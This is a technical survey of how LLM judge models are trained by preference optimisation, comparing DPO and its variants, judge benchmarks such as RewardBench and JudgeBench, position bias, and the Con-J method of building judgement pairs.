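# Training judge models by preference optimisation on small curated datasets

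## Judge models, preference data and how judges are scored

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that evaluates the outputs of other models. Most commonly, it reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, filter training data, choose among candidate answers, and supply the reward when training another model. Human graders could do the same work, but they are slower and more expensive. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) write in *JudgeBench* that crowd workers also make mistakes when the answers involve hard mathematics or code.

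Developers can prompt any strong general model to act as a judge. They usually train a specialised one because preferences vary between settings. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used a commercial dataset of creative writing, a prompted GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on 55.6% of the test pairs, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of labels agreed on 72.4%. The dataset held about 120,000 samples, so this result is not evidence about small datasets. Cost is another reason to train a judge, since one that supplies rewards may have to read a huge number of answers in a single training run. But most of the trained judges that Tan and colleagues tested on difficult questions scored below GPT-4o with a plain prompt, though many of them started from older and much weaker models.

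Suppose a user asks how long a journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. Answer A is "1 hour 35 minutes". Answer B is longer and friendlier. It counts two hours from 9:40 to 11:40, subtracts 15 minutes, and gets 1 hour 45 minutes. The two answers, with the label "A is better", form a *response pair*. A judge might write, "11:15 is 25 minutes before 11:40, so the journey lasts 1 hour 35 minutes. Answer B subtracts only 15. A is better." The last sentence is the *verdict*, the reasoning before it is the *rationale*, and the whole text is the *judgement*.

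If the same judge is run again on the same case with some randomness, it may instead praise B for showing its steps and end with "B is better". The two judgements form a *judgement pair*, and the one ending in "A is better" is labelled "better" because its verdict is correct. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen text relative to a rejected one, can train a judge on such pairs.

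### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A *scalar reward model* gives an answer a single number and writes no explanation. Developers build one by replacing a language model's final layer, which scores possible next words, with a linear layer that has one output. A *generative judge* keeps the original architecture and writes its judgement as ordinary text. Ye and colleagues' judge, for instance, fills in two fields, one for the rationale and one for the better answer.

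Ye and colleagues criticise scalar models for two reasons. The models give a score without an explanation that a person could check, and they easily pick up accidental patterns in their training data, such as longer answers winning more often. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, also criticise the lack of explanations, but point out that generative judges have biases too, including sensitivity to the length and order of the answers.

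Judges also differ in how many answers they see at once. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes pointwise judging, where the judge sees one candidate, from pairwise and listwise judging, where it compares several. Most scalar reward models are pointwise, although pairwise versions exist. A generative judge can work either way. It can see the train question with both answers and pick one, or it can rate each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate run.

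The order of the answers cannot affect direct scoring of this sort, because the judge never sees them together. But the ratings can be too coarse to separate the answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that generative models tend to give several candidates the same rating, which leaves the comparison undecided.

Scalar scores become predictions about preference through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

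P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a labeller will prefer A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. This loss is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. Choosing B makes the update push the two scores together, much more strongly than choosing A would push them apart.

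The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself, and raw scores from two reward models are not comparable. The difference determines the odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. If labellers split evenly over two poems, the difference should be zero. For the train question, where one answer is wrong, careful labellers would nearly always agree, so the difference should be large.

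### Two ways a judge enters training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example outputs. For a judge, each example consists of a case (the prompt and both answers) and a good judgement of it, and training raises the probability of that judgement word by word. The judgements may come from people or, very often, from a stronger model such as GPT-4. Ye and colleagues see a problem with this method because judgements with opposite verdicts can share almost all of their words, as when the numbers are swapped in "Answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2". A model that imitates both versions can lower its loss considerably by learning the shared wording, without learning which answer has the errors. SFT also needs somebody to write good judgements, which people find much harder than marking the better of two answers.

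Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those simpler marks. It usually begins with a model that has already gone through SFT. Labellers read prompts with candidate answers and choose the ones they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The model being trained, known as the *policy*, then writes answers to a stream of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. Developers also penalise the policy for drifting far from a *reference model*, a frozen copy kept for comparison, because it may otherwise find odd answers that the reward model overrates.

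A generative judge can replace the scalar reward model as the source of reward in this process. It reads the policy's answers to the training questions, and its verdicts determine which answers the policy learns to produce more often. The judge's weights stay fixed, and its errors carry over to the policy. If the judge favours friendly but wrong answers, the policy learns to write them. The same judge can also pick the best of several sampled answers without any training of the policy.

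The judge can also be the model being trained. The prompt then contains the question and both answers, the model's output is the judgement, and training rewards verdicts that match the label. Xu and colleagues gave their judge a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, with half a point added or subtracted for format. A verdict has only a few possible values, so a simple program can check it even when the underlying question has no simple check. But this kind of reward doesn't depend on whether the rationale is sound, so a judge that reaches "A is better" through bad arithmetic gets the same reward as one that does the arithmetic correctly.

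### What the benchmarks contain

Three public benchmarks recur in this literature. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of chosen and rejected answers, mostly taken from existing datasets. Its successor, by Malik and colleagues, is harder and normally has one correct answer and three wrong ones for each prompt. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. *JudgeBench*, by Tan and colleagues, is the smallest of the three and focuses on questions where the correct answer is hard to recognise.

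| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,985 pairs | 1,865 prompts | 350 pairs |
| Parts | chat 358, hard chat 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 | factuality 475, precise instructions 160, maths 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 | knowledge 154, reasoning 98, maths 56, coding 42 |
| A correct result | chosen answer scores higher | correct answer ranks first of four (special rule for the ties part) | correct answer wins over both orders |
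| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% with independent guesses and no ties |

The labels mean different things in different domains. In RewardBench's code pairs, the rejected answer contains a bug, so the label is close to objective. In most of the safety pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal, which reflects a policy about what models should do. Many chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's. RewardBench 2 uses a different check for each domain. Small programs test whether an answer followed a precise instruction, and people verified every maths item. For factuality, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, so a judge's factuality score partly measures its agreement with other judges.

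Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench by having GPT-4o answer each question several times and keeping the questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so style offers few clues to which is right. The label depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right result by faulty reasoning still counts as correct. The method also puts the model that wrote the pairs at a disadvantage as a judge. When the team rebuilt the set with Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the writer, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

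Other test sets record which answers people preferred. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* includes 16,038 human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. A visitor in a hurry might well vote for answer B in the train example, because it is friendly and shows its steps. The human-preference label would then be B and the correctness label A, so no judge could match both. People also disagree with one another, which is why Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%. A score of 68% may therefore be close to the best possible on such a set, but on JudgeBench it would mean failing on nearly a third of pairs that have a checkable answer.

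The overall RewardBench 2 score weights its six domains equally, so the 102 prompts in the Ties domain count for as much as the 495 in Focus. Scores on small subsets are also noisy. For a judge near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is roughly 5 percentage points on all 350 JudgeBench pairs and 15 points on the 42 coding pairs. A reported gain of three or four points on the full benchmark could therefore easily be luck, unless a paired comparison of both judges on the same items shows otherwise.

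RewardBench and RewardBench 2 treat ties differently. RewardBench records a win only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher than the rejected one, so a tie counts as a failure. When generative judges rate the four answers in RewardBench 2 separately, Malik and colleagues split the credit for ties. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it ties for first place with one other answer, 0.33 with two others and 0.25 with all three. They also tried asking judges to pick the best of the four directly, and they report whichever method gave each model the higher score, which slightly inflates generative judges' scores.

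The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap in score between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

### Position bias and consistent accuracy

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picks "1 hour 35 minutes" when that answer comes first and "1 hour 45 minutes" when the order is reversed, it has picked the first answer both times. The standard test is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues define *consistency* as the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer both times, and *consistent accuracy* as the share on which it picks the correct answer both times.

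Some developers record a reversal as a tie, as Li and colleagues describe. Tan and colleagues count a reversal as an error, along with a tie in both orders. They count one correct verdict and one tie as correct.

Requiring a judge to be right in both orders changes the score it can get by chance. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time in a single order, but only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time in both orders if its guesses are independent. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% on a single-order test with balanced positions and 0% on consistent accuracy. A judge that follows a rule unrelated to position or quality, such as preferring the answer with more commas, is perfectly consistent and scores about 50% under either measure. Allowing ties raises a random guesser's score from 1/4 to 1/3 under the JudgeBench rule, if it chooses evenly among A, B and "tie".

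Tan and colleagues nevertheless take 50% as the random level and describe GPT-4o, which scores 50.9% with a simple prompt, as no better than guessing. This is too harsh, because a judge can score 50% while doing much better than chance. If a judge always judges a third of the pairs correctly and chooses at random on the rest, independently in each order, its consistent accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 50%, and its accuracy in a single order is 67%.

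If a judge cannot declare ties, its average single-order accuracy equals its consistent accuracy plus half the share of pairs on which it reverses itself, because it is right in exactly one order on each of those pairs. Xu and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter judge from which they began training had 49.1% consistent accuracy (right in both orders) and 68.9% consistency on JudgeBench. It was wrong in both orders on 19.7% of pairs and reversed itself on 31.1%, so its average single-order accuracy was about 65%.

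## The DPO loss and its variants when the output is a judgement

RLHF takes two rounds of training, one for the reward model and one for the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both with a single round on the preference pairs themselves. They designed the method for models that write summaries or answer users, so their pairs consist of two answers. The same algebra works for a judge, with these meanings for the symbols:

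- x is the evaluation prompt, which contains the instruction to act as a judge, the question and both answers.
- j is a judgement of x. The chosen judgement is j⁺ and the rejected one is j⁻.
- π(j|x) is the probability that the judge in training writes exactly the text j. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in j.
- π_ref(j|x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally the judge as it was before training.
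- r(x, j) is a reward for the judgement j. It does not score answer A or answer B.
- β (beta) is a positive number, often 0.1, that sets the cost of moving away from the reference model.

For the train question, x contains the question and the two journey times, j⁺ ends in "A is better", and j⁻ ends in "B is better".

### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the usual objective of RLHF:

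maximise E[r(x, j)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over judgements that the judge writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(j|x)/π_ref(j|x)) over the same judgements. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical and grows as they become more different. The penalty discourages outputs that the reward overrates. As Rafailov and colleagues note, it also keeps the model from writing the same high-reward output every time.

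Both terms are averages over the same judgements, so they combine into E[r(x, j) − β log(π/π_ref)]. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising E[log(π/π_ref) − r(x, j)/β]. Now define a new distribution,

π\*(j|x) = π_ref(j|x) × exp(r(x, j)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(j|x) × exp(r(x, j)/β) over all possible judgements, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π\*. So π\* is the optimal judge.

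Suppose a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model picks the correct verdict, A, on the train question 60% of the time. The optimal judge then picks A 80% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. A drawback of the formula is that two judgements that both end in "A is better" earn the same reward regardless of how sound their reasoning is, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model.

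Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal judge:

r(x, j) = β log(π\*(j|x)/π_ref(j|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both judgements have the same evaluation prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

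P(j⁺ beats j⁻) = sigmoid(β log(π\*(j⁺|x)/π_ref(j⁺|x)) − β log(π\*(j⁻|x)/π_ref(j⁻|x)))

Z(x) cancels only if both judgements in a pair have the same prompt x. Swapping the order of answers A and B changes x and therefore Z(x), so a judgement of one order cannot be paired with a judgement of the other.

The last step puts the judge in training, π, in place of the unknown π\*. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labelled order:

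loss = −log sigmoid(m)

m = β × ([log π(j⁺|x) − log π_ref(j⁺|x)] − [log π(j⁻|x) − log π_ref(j⁻|x)])

The quantity m is the *margin*, and β multiplies the gap between the two judgements' changes in log-probability since the start of training. For each pair, the loss needs four numbers, which are the log-probabilities of both judgements under the current model and the starting model. The judge doesn't have to write anything during training, but the judgements must already exist. Ye and colleagues trained their judge with this loss plus a very small imitation term.

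The Bradley-Terry model fits human preferences better than it fits most judgement pairs. People disagree, so the better of two poems might win 70% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 0.85. When the label depends on whether the verdict matches a known answer, the correct judgement wins every time. The sigmoid approaches 1 only as the margin grows without bound, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

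### A worked example, beta and the gradient

Suppose the chosen judgement starts with a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one with −21. After some training, they are at −19 and −25. The chosen judgement has risen by 1 and the rejected one has fallen by 4, so the gap between them has widened by 5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, the modelled probability that the chosen judgement wins is sigmoid(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47. Before training, the margin was 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

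The chosen judgement has become 2.7 times as likely and the rejected one about 55 times less likely, so most of the margin came from making the rejected judgement less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen judgement had fallen to −22 and the rejected one to −28.

The gradient shows how strongly each pair moves the model:

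gradient of the loss = −β × sigmoid(−m) × [∇ log π(j⁺|x) − ∇ log π(j⁻|x)]

Training moves the model's weights against this gradient. The bracket gives the direction, which raises the chosen judgement's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor sigmoid(−m) equals 1 minus the modelled probability, and it acts as a weight on the pair. (The appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper interchanges the chosen and rejected outputs in this weight. The main text has it right.)

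| Margin | Gap needed at β = 0.1 | Gap needed at β = 0.5 | Modelled probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | −4 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

A pair with a margin of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a pair with a margin of 0. The model already orders it correctly, and widening the margin further would barely reduce the loss. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version without the weight, which treated every pair equally regardless of its margin, and found that the language model could degenerate.

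The two gap columns show that with a smaller β, the judge moves much further from the reference model before a pair stops having much effect. The weight falls to 0.12 at a gap of 4 when β = 0.5, but only at a gap of 20 when β = 0.1. This matches the original objective, where a small β penalises drift from the reference model only lightly.

The margin measures change since the start of training, so it doesn't show which judgement is currently more likely. Every pair begins with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, however well or badly the starting model ranks it. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen judgement a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −20. If training raises the chosen judgement's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's, the loss again falls to 0.47, but the rejected judgement is still about 150 times as likely.

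### Why imitation alone may fail

The obvious alternative to DPO is SFT on the correct judgements, but the shared wording that Ye and colleagues object to could account for most of the reduction in loss. In a rough example, a judgement has 100 tokens, of which one states the verdict and the other 99 are fairly formulaic. If SFT lowers the average loss on the formulaic tokens from 0.5 to 0.2, the total loss falls by about 30. Going from a coin flip to certainty on the verdict lowers it by at most log 2, or 0.69. The judge could therefore achieve about 98% of the available improvement by learning the formulaic wording, without getting any better at telling good answers from bad ones.

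DPO computes its margin by subtracting the log-ratio of the rejected judgement j⁻ from that of the preferred judgement j⁺. If the two are identical up to the verdict, the shared tokens have the same probabilities in both and cancel, so the margin comes entirely from the verdict. But two separately sampled rationales usually diverge after a few words, and only the tokens before that point cancel. The margin can then also grow because the judge learns to avoid a phrase that happened to occur in the rejected rationale.

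SFT also has no term that lowers the probability of bad outputs. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on only the chosen answers from a dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers. Both rose, and the rejected answers sometimes had the higher log-probability. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own correct solutions to school maths problems.

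These plots are inconclusive for judges, because both experiments used answers, not judgements, and a rise in both probabilities is harmless if the probability of the correct judgement rises more. But Ye and colleagues found that their judge barely improved when they trained it on correct judgements alone, without the DPO loss.

### Adding a likelihood term to DPO

DPO can lower its loss while the chosen judgement becomes less likely. The most common repair in the judge literature adds an SFT term for the chosen judgement, so that training also raises its probability directly. Pang and colleagues write the combined loss as

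loss = DPO loss − α × log π(j⁺|x) / length of j⁺,

where α (alpha) sets the strength of the added term. If the chosen judgement in the worked example is 40 tokens long, the new term is 19/40 = 0.475 at α = 1, and the total loss is about 0.95.

In the worked example, the DPO term contributes β × 0.38 = 0.038 to the upward gradient on the chosen judgement's log-probability, and the likelihood term adds 1/40 = 0.025. When the margin reaches 5, the DPO contribution has dropped to 0.0007, while the likelihood contribution is still 0.025. Late in training, the update on a well-separated pair therefore comes almost entirely from the likelihood term, which trains the model to imitate the chosen judgement.

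Pang and colleagues tested the combined loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with 55,000 to 60,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. One round of training with it gave 73.1% accuracy, against 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs. Running SFT before plain DPO gave 60.3%, so it was no substitute for the extra term in the loss. Plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, while the combined loss made them more likely. The accuracy gain is large, but it was measured on a model that solves problems, and a judge may not gain as much.

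The strength of the term varies widely between judges. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on an 8-billion-parameter judge, describes the loss of Pang and colleagues with α = 1. Ye and colleagues also describe their loss as combining DPO and SFT, but they set α to 0.000001 and do not divide by length. With β = 0.1 and the numbers of the worked example, their SFT term would be about 38,000 times weaker than the DPO term, so their judge is in effect a test of plain DPO.

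People often call the combined loss RPO, which Pang and colleagues use to mean "reasoning preference optimization". This causes some confusion because *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a different method, which compares responses to different prompts as well as to the same prompt.

### IPO, KTO and ORPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the margin a fixed target. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared error:

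loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

As *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, every pair then has the same target margin of 1/2. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5, which the pair in the worked example has just reached. IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it with a weight of 0.38. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would push it back towards 5.

IPO's target comes from a different objective. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO maximises the probability of beating a fixed opponent instead of maximising an estimated reward, with the same kind of KL penalty. This probability cannot exceed 1, but the reward that DPO infers from a pair whose winner is certain has no limit. IPO may therefore reduce overfitting.

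*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can reach zero IPO loss and still have the wrong order if the reference model favoured the rejected output by more than IPO's fixed target gap. For example, if the rejected judgement starts 8 ahead in log-probability and the target is 5, training to zero loss leaves it 3 ahead, or about 20 times as likely as the chosen one.

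Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does without pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, label each output separately as desirable or undesirable. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let ρ be the change in a judgement's log-probability since the start of training, and let z be an estimate of how far the judge has drifted from the reference model overall. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the losses are:

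- desirable judgement: 1 − sigmoid(β(ρ − z))
- undesirable judgement: 1 − sigmoid(β(z − ρ))

In the worked example, ρ is 1 for the chosen judgement and −4 for the rejected one. If z is also 1, the chosen judgement's KTO loss is still 0.5, as it was before training, because its ρ is no greater than the general drift, z. The rejected judgement's loss has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

KTO's practical advantage for training a judge is that it can use cases on which every sampled judgement has the same verdict. If a judge gets the train question right eight times out of eight, KTO can label all eight judgements as desirable, whereas DPO needs a wrong judgement to form a pair and has to drop the case or get a wrong judgement another way.

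KTO also treats hard examples differently from DPO. Under DPO, the weight on a pair approaches its maximum as the model gets the pair more badly wrong. Under KTO, the weight is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the sigmoid in the loss, so it shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. When the sigmoid's argument is −5, the weight is 0.99 under DPO and 0.007 under KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as useful when labels are noisy, because an example the model gets badly wrong may be mislabelled. They also acknowledge that KTO may ignore hard examples the model needs to learn.

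Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), the method of Hong and colleagues, removes the reference model. It adds a preference term to ordinary SFT:

loss = SFT loss + λ × (−log sigmoid(log(odds(j⁺)/odds(j⁻))))

The odds are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric average of the token probabilities. With 40 tokens in each judgement of the worked example, P is 0.62 for the chosen judgement and 0.54 for the rejected one. The odds are 1.64 and 1.15, and the preference term is 0.53. Hong and colleagues weighted this term by a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models, so the SFT loss, 0.475 here, makes up most of the total.

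ORPO needs only one model in memory and no separate SFT stage. Because it has no reference model, its loss depends on how likely the current model finds one judgement relative to the other, not on how much that has changed since training began. A pair that the starting model already orders correctly therefore gets less weight from the first step, unlike in DPO, where all pairs start with equal weight.

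| Loss | Training data | Reference model | Effect on a pair or judgement the model already gets right by a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | judgement pairs | yes | almost none |
| DPO with likelihood term | judgement pairs | yes | keeps raising the chosen judgement |
| IPO | judgement pairs | yes | pulls the gap back to its target |
| KTO | single judgements, labelled good or bad | yes | almost none |
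| ORPO | judgement pairs | no | keeps raising the chosen judgement |

### Comparisons on judges

In October 2024, Atla, a company that sells AI evaluators, compared three of these objectives in two experiments, described in *Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024). In one, it trained a 70-billion-parameter judge with SFT alone. The judge improved on data similar to its training data, but on other data it scored lower overall than the original Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In a blinded comparison of written critiques, the team preferred the original model's output on five of six tasks.

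For the other experiment, Atla started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained one judge with SFT, one with DPO and one with RPO, using two training datasets that the post does not name or size. Andrei expands RPO as "relative preference optimization" but describes a loss that combines SFT and DPO. *Atla Selene Mini* later used the label "RPO" for the α of Pang and colleagues' loss, so this is almost certainly the likelihood version. The team tested the judges on four benchmarks:

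| Benchmark or measure | Result |
|---|---|
| PreferenceCollection | DPO best, 98.89% accuracy |
| RewardBench | RPO best, 81.96% accuracy |
| UltraFeedback, without written reasoning | RPO best, 0.57 |
| BiGGen-Bench | RPO slightly below the untrained model, above SFT |
| Average Pearson correlation with reference scores | RPO 0.49, SFT 0.43, DPO 0.43 |

A Pearson correlation of 1 means the judge's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the reference scores. On this average, plain DPO did no better than SFT. This supports adding a likelihood term to DPO more than preference training in general, although Andrei draws both conclusions. The results come from a single base model, and the post reports no repeated runs or error margins. Atla also had a commercial interest in finding a good recipe, although it had no obvious reason to favour RPO over DPO.

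Andrei attributes RPO's advantage to a wider gap between the probabilities of good and bad judgements, but this is doubtful as a full explanation. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, the gap kept growing both with and without the likelihood term, but accuracy differed by 11 points. The probability of the chosen output fits their results better, since it rose with the term and fell without it.

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, compared DPO, KTO and ORPO for training a judge that selects the best of several computer programs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each loss and checked whether the selected programs passed all their tests. DPO and ORPO both reached 81.7% on 131 problems, and KTO reached 83.2%, a difference of two problems. The judge's choice could affect the result on only about 31 problems, since on the rest either all the candidate programs passed or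 none did. When the team evaluated a smaller judge with ten random seeds, the standard deviation of its score was 1.3 points, nearly as large as KTO's lead.

The losses differ more outside judging, but which one scores best depends on who ran the test. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one chat model on the same data with each loss and measured 53.5% on GSM8K for KTO, 40.0% for DPO and 36.5% for ORPO. Hong and colleagues tested chat models on other benchmarks and found ORPO ahead of DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. For judges, there is so far some evidence for adding a likelihood term to DPO, but hardly any for choosing between DPO, KTO and ORPO.

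## How preference pairs for a judge are made

A preference pair can contain two responses or two judgements, and the choice determines what the model learns. With a response pair on the train question, the prompt is the question alone, and DPO makes the model more likely to write "1 hour 35 minutes" than "1 hour 45 minutes". With a judgement pair, the prompt also contains both answers, and DPO makes the model more likely to write a judgement that ends in "A is better".

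Training on response pairs can still improve a judge, because a model that gets better at working out journey times should also get better at checking them. But the loss doesn't measure this transfer from answering to judging. The model never has to compare two answers in its prompt, so training doesn't discourage it from favouring whichever comes first, and gives it no practice at weighing a curt correct answer against a friendly wrong one. Judgement pairs train the model directly on such comparisons.

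A model trained with DPO on response pairs can also judge answers without generating any text, though it then gives no rationale. DPO implies a reward for each answer, β log(π/π_ref), and the verdict is the answer with the higher reward. Computing this reward requires both the trained model and the reference model. The method is in effect a scalar reward model with a different architecture.

The label on a response pair is also ambiguous. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* that the chosen answer may differ from the rejected one in accuracy, style and depth at once, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Their method starts from a written standard and generates prompts and answers around it. One judge scores each answer against the standard, and a second scores its overall quality. The method keeps prompts where meeting the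 standard also raises overall quality, and ranks pairs by how closely the quality gap follows the standard. Training on 20,000 of these pairs beat training on 35,000 human-labelled ones on four benchmarks. But those benchmarks test how well a model follows instructions and writes, so the result isn't evidence about judging.

To train a judge, developers usually put both responses from a labelled pair in the prompt and sample several judgements. They then sort the judgements by whether the verdict matches the label. A verdict can still match the label for a reason the labeller never had in mind.

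### Con-J: sorting the model's own judgements

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, the final version of their 2024 paper, call their method Con-J, after the "contrastive judgments" it trains on. It starts from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and processes each labelled response pair as follows:

1. The model reads the question and both answers and writes eight judgements, with enough randomness for them to differ.
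2. A program compares each verdict with the human label. Judgements with the right verdict can serve as chosen outputs. Judgements with the wrong verdict, or with no readable verdict, can serve as rejected ones.
3. The method combines chosen and rejected judgements into pairs.
4. The model judges the case twice more with a hint in the prompt. One hint states correctly which answer is better, and the other states the opposite. The two judgements form one more pair.

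DPO then trains the model on all these pairs, using the ordinary prompt without a hint.

Judgements with no readable verdict include those that hit the 512-token limit before giving a verdict. Ye and colleagues found that if they didn't treat these as rejected, the judge's outputs kept getting longer during training. The paper is inconsistent about the third step. Its pseudocode pairs every chosen judgement with every rejected one, which gives 16 pairs when the eight judgements split evenly, but the text gives a maximum of four.

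The hints are used because eight sampled judgements often reach the same verdict, which yields no pair. If the model has a 90% chance of reaching a particular verdict on a case, all eight judgements will agree about 43% of the time. At 60%, they will agree only about 2% of the time. Without hints, the training set therefore consists mostly of cases on which the model's verdict varies. It loses easy cases, which matters little, but also cases that the model reliably gets wrong, from which it could learn the most.

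The drawback of hinting is that the model writes its rationale to fit a conclusion it already has. On the train question, it might praise answer B for showing its steps if told that B is better, and praise A for being concise if told that A is better. DPO would then raise the probability of the judgement that favours A, although the model didn't check the arithmetic for either rationale.

To build a DPO judge as a baseline, Xu and colleagues sampled 20 judgements per case from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. When all 20 verdicts agreed, they instead removed the request for a rationale and trained on the verdict alone. This keeps the case without inventing an argument for the wrong verdict, but it gives the judge no example of how to reason about the case.

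### What the Con-J ablations show

Ye and colleagues trained separate judges on about 120,000 labelled samples for Creation (tasks such as poems and headlines), 50,000 for Math and 50,000 for Code. One annotator labelled each sample and another verified it. These datasets are large, and the version of Con-J trained on public data also used a large collection, of about 80,000 response pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on held-out samples from the three commercial datasets.

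| Version | Creation | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| Con-J without hints | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without the SFT term | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Full Con-J | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Scalar reward model, same data | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

SFT on correct judgements gained at most 1.8 points over the untrained model, while DPO without hints gained 6.5 to 14. This is the paper's best evidence for training on contrasts, but the comparison may be unfair to SFT. Ye and colleagues give one learning rate for Con-J, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and mention no other for the SFT version. Xu and colleagues used the same rate for their DPO judge but a rate 20 times higher for their SFT judge. If Ye and colleagues trained both versions at the DPO rate, training may have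 barely changed the SFT version.

Hints added another 11.1 points on Creation, 7.6 on Math and 1.9 on Code, though the gain on Code was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to covering cases where the samples agree. But their pseudocode adds a hint pair for every case, so removing hints also removes a lot of training data. The final Math judge was trained on 64,000 judgement pairs from a dataset of about 50,000 cases, so hint pairs were probably the majority. A fairer test would have compared training sets of equal size with and without hint pairs.

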